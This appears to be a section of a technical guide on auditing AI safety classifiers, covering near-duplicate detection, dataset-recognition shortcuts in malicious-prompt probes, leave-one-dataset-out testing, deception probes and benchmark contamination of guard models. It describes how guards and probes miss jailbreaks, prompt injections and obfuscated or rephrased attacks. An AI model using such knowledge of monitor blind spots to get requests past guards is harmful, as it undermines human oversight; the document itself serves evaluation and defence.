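Building the network from all the folds would be leakage if the result were meant to describe next month's prompts. The pool has about 18 prompts per intent, so many of a held-out prompt's 20 neighbours may share its intent. A new kind of request would have no such neighbours, and its nearest ones would be farther away than those of any prompt in the test. To estimate performance on such requests, the auditor should build the network from the training folds and attach each held-out prompt to it separately.

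The transductive features brought no consistent gain. Adding them, together with the benchmark's own category labels, changed the number of hidden failures found from 201 to 198 for one model and from 40 to 44 for the other. This comparison doesn't measure the leak, because that would require building the same features without the held-out text.

*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) shows that preprocessing can introduce a large bias into cross-validation even when it ignores the labels. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), summarising that work, adds that the bias can go in either direction. Statisticians have disagreed about whether unlabelled data can bias a test. Standard advice allowed selecting the 1,000 inputs with the highest variance across all samples before cross-validating, because the selection ignores the labels.

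For example, suppose an input has variance σ² and the auditor subtracts its average over n items. If the test item is one of them, it pulls the average towards itself, so its difference from the average has variance σ²(1 − 1/n). For a new item the variance is σ²(1 + 1/n). With ten items these are 0.9σ² and 1.1σ², but with 1,000 they are 0.999σ² and 1.001σ². This fits Roth's finding that scaling on all the data made no measurable difference. Neighbourhood features are riskier because each one depends on only a few items, however large the dataset.

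### Finding groups that nobody recorded

The best way to know which records belong to the same group is to store each record's parent when creating it. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test for prompt-injection detectors, includes attacks disguised with digits, look-alike letters or invisible characters, and keeps each seed and its variants on the same side of the split. This is easy for whoever made the copies, but an auditor who merges several public datasets usually has to infer the groups from the text.

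Exact matching finds only texts that are identical apart from spacing and capital letters. Comparing short strings also finds near-copies. Goehausen and Sousa list every run of five characters in each text and compare two texts by their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. Texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more go into one group.

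Their 12,111 samples form 73 million pairs, too many to compare conveniently, so they use a shortcut called MinHash. It assigns each distinct run a random number and keeps the lowest number in each text. The probability that two texts have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this many times gives a good estimate of that similarity. Only pairs that match often enough need closer comparison.

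A similarity cut-off of 0.8 can miss lightly edited copies and group unrelated requests. A 100-character prompt has 96 five-character runs. Replacing one six-letter word changes ten of them, so the similarity is 86/106, or 0.81. Replacing two such words in different places lowers it to 0.66, which is below the cut-off. Changing every fifth character leaves no shared runs. Two unrelated 100-character requests inside the same 900-character jailbreak template have a similarity of 0.81, so they are grouped together.

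Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that heavy paraphrase, translation and encoding tricks get past their method, and they plan to add embeddings. Embeddings can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. But they can also place a request for bomb-making instructions close to a question about bomb disposal, and no similarity threshold separates copies from prompts that only share a topic.

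If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three must go in one fold, even if A and C have little in common. With a low similarity cut-off, such chains can join most of the dataset into one group and make cross-validation impossible.

The cut-off, and how strictly the split enforces it, can change which model looks best. *Refnd* (2026) compares three ways of splitting data on short proteins that kill microbes. The models predicted each protein's potency and were scored by how well their predictions correlated with the measured values.

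| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Clustered by similarity, some close pairs still divided | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Similarity limit strictly enforced | Slightly better | Slightly worse |

Much of the neural network's advantage came from proteins that resembled its training data. An auditor comparing a flexible second stage with a plain regression could likewise mistake an advantage on near-copies for a better model.

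Splitting data by known groups doesn't remove the need to search for near-copies. In a test of *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leakage in biomedical data, the duplicate search flagged 21,435 pairs of near-identical samples even though the analysis held out whole studies. Some patients had probably contributed to more than one study. An auditor who groups by prompt should likewise search for prompts that appear more than once under different IDs.

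Since no cut-off is clearly right, the auditor can report the AUC at several cut-offs. If the AUC stays near 0.90 as the cut-off falls and more records merge, near-copies aren't inflating it. If it drops to 0.75, the auditor should read a sample of the newly merged pairs. If they are copies, the lower AUC is the accurate one. If they only share a topic, the lower AUC measures how the stack would do on topics missing from its training data, which may be harder than the task it will be used for.

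## Classifiers that recognise the dataset instead of the harm

Sometimes an auditor needs to keep a whole dataset together as one group. Harmful responses are rare in most chatbots' traffic, so an auditor may add harmful examples from public benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks contain only harmful items, and many collections of ordinary requests contain only safe ones. Once the auditor pools them, a classifier can label an item correctly by recognising which dataset it came from.

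Suppose the auditor has 820 labelled responses from the chatbot, only 20 of them harmful, and adds 180 harmful ones from a benchmark. The total is 1,000 pairs, 200 of them harmful, as before. Suppose also that a base model detects only the benchmark's style, so it gives those 180 items a high score and everything else the same low score. It misses the chatbot's 20 harmful responses, which are 10% of the harmful items, and raises no false alarms. Its AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. On the chatbot's future responses, it detects none of the harmful ones and its AUC is 0.5.

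Out-of-fold scores don't prevent a base model from recognising the dataset instead of the harm. With five random folds, about 36 of the benchmark's items are in the held-out fold and the other 144 are in the training folds, so every copy of the base model learns the benchmark's style. The second stage will then give this base model more weight than a guard model with a genuine AUC of 0.85. Removing near-copies doesn't help either, because the benchmark's items may share only a format or a way of phrasing requests.

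Biologists have the same problem when they pool datasets. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) shows that cross-validation can give badly wrong performance estimates when technical differences between the datasets coincide with the outcome the classifier should predict.

### Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another

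In the extreme case, the training set combines one harmful dataset with one safe one, so an example's source determines its label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes this way in *False Sense of Security* to detect malicious prompts, using Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the safe half. They then tested the probes on datasets left out of training. The table gives accuracy for two of their seven language models.

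| Model and harmful training set | Same two datasets | Dolly (all safe) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

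The last probe flagged 10% of Dolly's safe prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones, so moving its threshold alone wouldn't fix it. It may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions, since HarmBench's requests are mostly phrased as instructions, like Alpaca's.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded these prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

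A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets. This proves that the datasets differ in vocabulary, but not that the probes relied on those differences. The rewritten prompts are better evidence of that, but they don't prove that probes can't detect harm. The training data contained no harmless prompts in the harmful datasets' style, so training didn't require the probes to distinguish harm from style.

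### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, the auditor uses grouped folds with the whole dataset as the group. Call the datasets D₁ to D_J. The result for dataset j is

result_j = metric(f^(−j), D_j)

where f^(−j) is the classifier trained on every dataset except D_j. The metric can be the AUC if D_j contains both harmful and safe items. If it contains only one kind, the auditor can measure only the share that the classifier gets right.

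In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested whether cross-validation predicts performance on a new source, using about 103,000 heart recordings from five sources. They set one source aside, estimated the AUC by cross-validating on the other four, and compared the estimate with the actual AUC on the fifth. They repeated this for each source, with four kinds of classifier.

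With random folds, the estimates were too high by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the classifier. When each source was its own fold, the average error was between −0.03 and +0.004. Slightly low estimates are expected because each test classifier learns from one fewer source than the final classifier. Individual estimates were much less reliable than the averages, and the errors for one of the neural networks had a standard deviation of 0.14.

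### Fomin's test on eighteen datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the method to probes that detect malicious prompts. The data are 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts, 47% of the total, include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model processes, such as emails). For testing, Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a closely related one, which left six datasets with only malicious prompts, five with only benign ones and six with both. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's activations at the end of the user's message.

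| Language model | AUC, five random folds | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points.)

A separate test set didn't reveal the problem. Six of the datasets come with official test prompts, and on these the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997. Those prompts come from the same sources as the training data. Holding out the entire dataset gave very different results:

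| Dataset | Accuracy on official test prompts | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The size of the drop is hard to predict. InjecAgent is a dataset of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks despite never having trained on it, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

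### Why the accuracy drops

Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them zero for any given prompt. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probe uses. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. So the information needed for the shortcut is present, but this doesn't prove that the probe uses it.

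To look for features that work as shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset was missing:

retention of feature i = the smallest value, over all j, of w_i^(−j) / w_i

A retention near 1 means the feature's weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, 14 had a retention below 0.5. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.3 would give 7 features, and 0.7 would give 28.

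Removing these 14 features barely changed the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. It should have risen if the features caused the drop, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The result rules out those 14 features as the cause, but it is only weak evidence against dataset recognition in general, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and many of the others probably carry similar information.

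Seven attempts to fix the problem also failed. Fomin tried the last one on Gemma and the others on Llama.

| Attempted fix | Change in leave-one-dataset-out performance |
|---|---|
| Training the network so that its features don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 points |
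| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 points |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset also help detect attacks. Some overlap is inevitable in data like these, because anything that detects malice also helps distinguish an entirely malicious dataset from an entirely benign one.

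Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation. On five mixed datasets, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower with the dataset held out than in ordinary cross-validation. Fomin left out a sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Including it raises the average gap to 41.1 points. A gap that large is impossible in the main results, where accuracy on every mixed dataset was at least 63%, so Fomin probably retrained the probes on mixed datasets alone. A mixed dataset can have its own shortcuts, for example if its creators wrote the safe prompts themselves and collected the attacks from elsewhere. The held-out dataset may also contain a kind of attack that the other datasets don't, which would lower accuracy even for a classifier that uses no shortcuts.

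### Scores from different held-out models

In this kind of test, a different classifier scores each dataset, and one classifier may give consistently higher scores than another. Combining their scores into one AUC can then misrepresent how well they rank prompts.

The simplest cause is the base-rate effect described earlier for leave-one-out. Without Mosscap, which is entirely malicious, about 41% of Fomin's training prompts are malicious. Without Dolly, which is entirely benign, about 52% are. A model that predicts only the base rate would therefore score Mosscap's attacks below Dolly's harmless questions. Fomin avoided this by giving the two classes equal total weight in every fit, but scores still differ between datasets for other reasons. The best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Part of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 could therefore come from combining scores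 that aren't comparable. AUCs calculated within a single mixed dataset avoid this problem, and they ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

David and Fomin (2026) warn about this in a follow-up study, *Prompted to Discriminate*, which tested probes on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. They compared each benchmark's malicious prompts with a single shared pool of benign ones, which gives an AUC even for benchmarks with no benign prompts. The malicious and benign scores usually come from different held-out models, so David and Fomin advise readers to rely on differences between probe designs rather than on the AUCs themselves. If the offsets between the models' scores are similar for both designs, they largely cancel out.

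The design they tested adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and applies the probe at the end of that instruction. The table shows averages over the nine benchmarks, each held out in turn.

| Language model | AUC without instruction | AUC with instruction | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
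| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |

Asking for meaningless labels, A or B, raised the AUC about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". In Gemma, the directions separating malicious from benign activations were almost unrelated across datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 (1 would mean identical directions). The instruction raised this to 0.90. So at least some of the drop in performance on new datasets depends on how the auditor reads the model. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, even the improved probes missed about half or more of the attacks.

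An auditor can avoid the offsets by excluding one benign dataset from all training and using every held-out model to score it. Each AUC then compares malicious and benign prompts scored by the same classifier.

### Probes for deception

The contrast is even larger for probes meant to detect when a language model is deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues used ten datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), each containing both honest and deceptive responses. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

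They then tested *transferred* probes, which had been trained only on simple factual statements. Before each statement, the language model received an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learned to distinguish the two instructions.

| Probe | Average AUC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Transferred, standard instruction | 0.689 |
| Transferred, best single instruction on validation data | 0.721 |
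| Transferred, best instruction for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best deception-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the test results. On one dataset the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, so it tended to give honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

An auditor shouldn't attribute the whole difference between 0.99 and 0.69 to shortcuts. The transferred probes were trained on about 200 short facts. A leave-one-dataset-out test would train them on the other datasets, which are much more like the test data. Some of the near-perfect results also come from very small tests. The smallest dataset has 54 responses, so testing on a fifth of it uses only 11.

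### Leakage or a change of distribution?

Whether this counts as leakage is debatable. In a pooled benchmark, an item's source reveals its label because of how the auditor chose which datasets to combine. The chatbot's harmful and harmless responses all come from the same source, so this connection will be missing in use, which fits the earlier definition of leakage. On this reading, 0.996 is wrong as an estimate of the classifier's accuracy, and the auditor should withdraw it.

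On the other reading, nothing leaked, because the training data contained no test items or near-copies of them. The 0.996 is a correct estimate for new prompts from the same 18 sources. The score drops on a new source because the distribution changed, as it did when the chatbot's users started writing in another language. The auditor can keep the figure but must say which sources it covers, and needs a separate estimate for any others.

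If the creators of each benchmark wrote another thousand prompts in the same way, a classifier that had memorised its test items would do worse on them. Fomin's probe would probably still score about 0.99, as it did on the official test prompts, so in that narrow sense the second reading is right. But hardly anyone commissions an audit to learn how well a classifier would do on more prompts from AdvBench. If the auditor reports 0.996 as the accuracy on a chatbot's traffic, the claim is false, whatever the error is called.

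Whether the problem is called leakage or a change of distribution affects the remedy. If it is leakage, the auditor can correct the estimate by splitting the same data differently. If the distribution has changed, a different split only measures how much accuracy varies between the available sources, and the auditor still needs labelled data from the chatbot itself. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), on classifiers of encrypted internet traffic, notes that people use "train-test leakage" for several situations that differ in what the training and test sets share, and that any grouped split still depends on the choice of group. An auditor can avoid the argument over names by stating exactly what was new in the test, such as new prompts from known benchmarks or entirely new benchmarks.

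If all 1,000 labelled responses had come from the chatbot, the problem wouldn't arise, and ordinary or prompt-grouped folds would be enough. In the example, the auditor can train on the 180 benchmark items but should estimate the miss rate from the chatbot's own 20 harmful responses. With so few, the estimate would be rough.

### Holding a source out of both stages

In a stack, neither stage should have trained on the source that the auditor uses for testing. The procedure is nested cross-validation with sources as the folds at both levels:

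1. Set aside one source, T.
2. For each other source S, fit the base models on everything except S and T, and use them to score S.
3. Fit the second stage on the scores from step 2.
4. Refit the base models on everything except T.
5. Run the finished stack on T.
6. Repeat with each source as T.

With 17 sources, this takes 153 fits per trained base model. Step 2 needs 136, one for each pair of sources S and T, because the model that leaves out both is the same whichever is the test source. Step 4 needs the other 17. The final stack takes only one more fit per base model, since the 17 models from step 4 can supply the out-of-fold scores for its second stage. This reuse works only if the auditor fixes all settings in advance. Holding out T does not prevent leakage through a frozen guard model whose developers may have trained it on T.

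If an auditor used random folds in step 2 and held out whole sources only for the test, the test would still be fair, but the second stage would learn to rely on base models that recognise sources. Ren, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-study Learning for Generalist and Specialist Predictions*, analysed a similar choice for data from several scientific studies. In their simplest example, two studies have n items each, and the studies' true averages vary with variance σ². Choosing the weights on the data that trained the base models underestimates the squared error on a new study by σ² + 1/n on average. More items per study shrink 1/n but not σ², and random folds within each study give almost the same answer as no folds. Scoring each study only with models trained on the other overestimates the error, by between (σ² + 1/n)/2 and σ² + 1/n.

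In simulations by Ren and colleagues, holding out whole studies gave better weights when the studies differed a lot and worse weights when they were similar. Each base model was trained on a single study, so the results apply only roughly to an audit. Safety benchmarks seem to differ enough for whole-source folds to be the better choice.

Sources with only one class also cause problems in the second stage, because the models that score each source have their own offset. The auditor can give both classes equal weight in every fit, or hold out each harmful-only source together with a safe-only one so that every fold contains both labels.

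### Where leave-one-dataset-out can mislead

Holding out one of two closely related sources doesn't make the test items new. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, and safety benchmarks often borrow from one another. When Fomin held out entire categories of prompt instead of single datasets, accuracy on those two benchmarks fell from 71% to 45%, although overall accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. Exact duplicates shared between datasets, all of them benign, also made up 10.5% of the data. When one dataset is held out, its duplicates in the other stay in the training data, so the true gap may be larger than the reported one.

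The sources may also differ from the traffic that the classifier will handle, which can make the result too high or too low. The share of positive items, for example, varies a lot between datasets. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which applies the same test to detectors of facial movements, lists one movement whose prevalence is 21% in one dataset and 7% in another. Such differences change precision and F1 even if the miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same.

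The number of datasets limits the precision of the result more than the number of prompts does. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's AUC, calculated as if all 105,000 prompts were independent. But accuracy on the 17 held-out datasets ranged from 43% to nearly 100%. If those datasets were a random sample of possible datasets, their average accuracy of 80.6% would have a standard error of about 4 points.

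Leave-one-dataset-out testing also doesn't show how a classifier handles people who adapt to it. Every held-out prompt was written before the classifier existed, whereas a real attacker can rephrase a request until it gets through. For this reason, Fomin recommends separate adversarial testing, even for a classifier that does equally well on old and new datasets.

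## Guard models already trained on the benchmark

Out-of-fold scores, grouped folds and held-out datasets all work by refitting a model without some of the data, which an auditor can't do with a frozen guard model. If the developer trained the guard on the auditor's benchmark, or on a closely related one, its scores partly repeat the labels. This problem, called *contamination*, mostly affects audits that rely on public benchmarks. A response that a chatbot wrote last week can't be in the training data of a guard released last year, although its prompt can be.

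### Why new folds don't help

A frozen guard gives an item the same score whichever fold the item is in, so splitting the data into folds doesn't remove leakage from the guard's training. Grouped folds don't help either, because they separate the auditor's items from one another, not from the developer's training data.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 unsafe items and the guard's developer trained on 400 of them. The guard catches 98% of those 400 and 70% of the other 600:

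0.98 × 400 + 0.70 × 600 = 392 + 420 = 812

The auditor reports a recall (the share of unsafe items caught) of 81.2%, but recall on new items is 70%, so the true miss rate is 30%, not 18.8%. Each of five random folds would contain about 80 seen and 120 unseen items, so all five would show a recall near 81.2%, and their agreement would make that figure look reliable.

If c is the share of unsafe items that the guard has seen, then

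reported recall = c × recall on seen items + (1 − c) × recall on new items

An auditor who knew c and the recall on seen items could calculate the recall on new items, but auditors usually know neither. If the guard's reported recall is 81.2% and it catches 98% of seen items, its recall on new items is 77% when c is 0.2 and 56% when c is 0.6.

Contamination also distorts the second stage. Suppose the guard flags 5% of safe items, and a logistic regression uses only its yes-or-no verdict. Fitted to the contaminated data, the regression gives a flag a weight of 4.4, but the right weight for new outputs is 3.8. A pass from the guard multiplies the odds of harm by 0.20 (0.188/0.95) instead of the correct 0.32 (0.30/0.95). The stack therefore underestimates the odds of harm by more than a third for everything the guard passes, and it takes stronger evidence from the other base models to outweigh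 a pass.

### How safety benchmarks are related

A guard's training data and a benchmark can be related without sharing a single identical item.

| What they share | Example | What the guard could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | PL-Guard's test items in the training data of Baszta, a Polish guard | The label of each item |
| Prompts, with new responses | BeaverTails and SafeRLHF; XSTest and XSTest-response | How often responses to a given prompt are harmful |
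| Authors or labelling rules | WildGuardMix's training and test parts | The style of the items and where their authors draw the line |

BeaverTails is a set of prompts and responses that people labelled for harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says that SafeRLHF uses the same pool of prompts, but with people comparing two responses to each. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, calls SafeRLHF a "sibling project" of BeaverTails.

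A guard can have been trained on prompts from BeaverTails even if its developer never used BeaverTails, because the two may share a source. Choi and colleagues trace BeaverTails to HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 and that includes prompts people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Google's guard ShieldGemma was also trained partly on HH-RLHF. Choi and colleagues used some HH-RLHF prompts in their own dataset, and found near-copies of 18.6% of that dataset's prompts in BeaverTails, compared with 5.1% in WildGuardMix and 5.7% in the benchmark SALAD-Bench. They attribute the higher figure to the shared source.

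Choi and colleagues report scores for BeaverDam, a guard trained on BeaverTails, that are consistent with this lineage. The table gives F1 scores for classifying responses.

| Benchmark | BeaverDam | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 89.9 | 84.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 72.1 | 64.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| HarmBench | 58.4 | 86.3 |

BeaverDam had the best score of all 16 tools on the first two benchmarks but was far behind WildGuard on the other three. Its lead on SafeRLHF can't come from recognising prompts alone, because Choi and colleagues kept only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response. BeaverDam more likely learned the labelling rules or the style of the responses.

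WildGuardMix has a training set, WildGuardTrain, and a test set of 1,725 items, WildGuardTest. The two sets contain different items but have the same authors and the same 13 risk categories. The guard model WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardTrain, had the highest F1 on the WildGuardTest prompts (88.7), but two other guards scored higher on the responses. People often write "WildGuardMix" without saying which set they used, and this matters for WildGuard because it was trained on one of them.

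XSTest has 450 prompts and tests whether models refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. The WildGuard paper introduced XSTest-response, which adds language models' answers to those prompts. A guard trained on XSTest would already have learned which prompts are harmless, although the labels in XSTest-response describe the answers.

When the same pipeline generates a guard's training and test data, it is hard to tell how much of the guard's score reflects real skill. Choi and colleagues generated both sets of prompts this way, covering finance, medicine and law. Their guard had an F1 of 93.3 on the test prompts, against 84.4 for WildGuard. When they retrained it without the specialised data, its F1 fell to 85.3, so nearly all of its lead came from those data. The guard may have learned the subject, patterns specific to the pipeline, or both. On responses, the same change lowered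 its score by only 0.7 points, and it still led WildGuard by more than 14 points.

### The Baszta audit

Developers can check for identical items because they have the training data. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) did this for a small guard for Polish text, which they had trained on 26,248 samples from public and synthetic sources. They searched the training and validation data for every benchmark item, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

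| Benchmark | Items | Found in the training pool | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard, test | 900 | 899 | Excluded the benchmark |
| PL-Guard, adversarial | 900 | 765 | Excluded the benchmark |
| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 1,000 | 149 | Dropped the matches, kept 851 |
| BAN-PL (moderated posts) | 24,000 | 461 | Dropped the matches, kept 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Kept everything |
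| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 1,725 | 0 | Kept everything |
| Gadzi Język (main benchmark) | 520 | 0 | Kept everything |

This happened because someone had added PL-Guard's two test sets to the training pool as ordinary sources. Baszta separated PL-Guard's unsafe items from its safe ones with an F1 of 0.997 and a false alarm rate of 1.0%, and it did no worse on the adversarial versions. Anyone who saw only these results could have taken Baszta for an excellent guard, but its F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67 on the four other public benchmarks that stayed in the comparison. Those benchmarks test different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure memorisation.

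The main benchmark had no items identical to the training data, but it still influenced the guard. Górski and colleagues saw that its prompts are phrased as commands and generated synthetic training prompts in that style. In a related experiment, removing all synthetic data lowered the average F1 over five harm categories from 0.633 to 0.472. Whether matching the benchmark's style counts as leakage depends on whether real users write the same way. Górski and colleagues also chose their best model by its results on this benchmark, which they acknowledge makes those results too favourable.

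Exact matching also misses near-copies. Some may remain among the 851 items that Górski and colleagues kept, because about 38% of the validation data comes from the same source as KLEJ CBD. They also compared Baszta with guards from other developers, whose training data they couldn't search, so they could only presume that the benchmarks were new to those guards.

Translation can also hide copies. PolyGuardPrompts-PL has exactly as many items as WildGuardTest and builds on WildGuard's categories, so it is probably a Polish translation of that test set. If so, a text search would find no matches for a guard trained on the English originals. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) describe a guard for Arabic and English whose safety data came from public English datasets. They translated the data into Arabic and had a panel of language models score every item again. A text search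 of an Arabic benchmark would probably miss these copies. Because of the new scores, the guard may also have learned different labels from the benchmark's, in which case contamination could lower its result.

### Public prompts and new prompts

When the training data is secret, an auditor can compare a guard's results on old and new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

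These accuracies aren't directly comparable. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, but only 7% of the new ones are, so a guard that passes almost everything scores much better on the public set. The last two columns below correct for this. They are estimated from each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts, assuming it is as accurate on the ten new harmless prompts as on the other harmless ones. The table covers the nine guards for which Young gives separate figures.

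| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
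| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Correcting for the different mix of prompts shrinks the drop from 26 points to about 3 for LlamaGuard-3-8B and from 28 to about 9 for ShieldGemma-9B. The correction slightly increases it for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, so the mix of prompts can't explain their drops.

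Contamination could explain these drops. The three guards that catch the most public prompts also lose the most on new ones, as we would expect if they had been trained on the public prompts. But this is weak evidence, because a guard that catches only 22% of the public prompts can't drop by more than 22 percentage points.

The new prompts are also harder, as Young acknowledges. Most of them place a request in a business or research setting, and Young chose styles that seemed likely to get past a guard. The published examples include a question about how to access a company's vendor database and another about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A guard could reasonably allow either one under its own policy.

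On the test set that Choi and colleagues wrote, however, WildGuard's F1 on prompts was 84.4, about the same as its average of 84.2 on six older benchmarks. If contamination had inflated its public scores by anything like 45 points, its score should have dropped there too, unless the new set happened to be much easier. Harder prompts therefore seem the better explanation for most of WildGuard's drop in Young's test. Choi and colleagues' comparison doesn't include Qwen3Guard, so the cause of its drop, the largest in Young's test, remains open.

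A clearer experiment would vary the prompts' age and difficulty separately. The auditor would write new prompts in the plain style of the old benchmarks and rewrite old prompts in a business setting. A drop in the guard's score on the new plain prompts would suggest contamination. If the score fell only when the setting changed, difficulty would be the more likely cause.

### A second stage that corrects the guard

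Contamination is a particular problem for a second stage that predicts a guard's errors, because the guard makes unusually few errors on items it has seen. Sandoval and Topcu's Regime-Conditional Verification is a second stage of this kind. It leaves the guard unchanged and reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the verdict of GPT-5-Nano, a language-model judge that applies the deployer's written safety policy. The judge agreed with the two test datasets' own labels on 92% and 93% of items.

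The system handles each prompt-response pair as follows:

1. The guard labels the pair safe or unsafe.
2. The system reads the guard's internal activations at the point of decision, which are 4,096 or 5,120 numbers depending on the guard.
3. A probe estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. There is one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones.
4. If the probability is below 0.5, the system reverses the verdict.

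A single linear probe would have to use the same combination of activations to detect both harm missed by a "safe" verdict and harmless content blocked by an "unsafe" one. Separate probes for the two verdicts gave better agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons.

Sandoval and Topcu used 45% of the data to fit the probes, 35% to choose the penalty on large weights and to calibrate the probabilities, and 20% for testing. They kept all responses to the same prompt in one part and repeated the procedure with ten random splits. In the table, "recovered" is the share of unsafe items missed by the guard that the system corrected.

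| Guard and dataset | Agreement with policy | Recovered | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 0.81 | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 0.70 | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 0.38 | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 0.55 | 0.5% → 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 0.35 | 4.1% → 2.6% |
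| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 0.29 | 3.8% → 2.6% |

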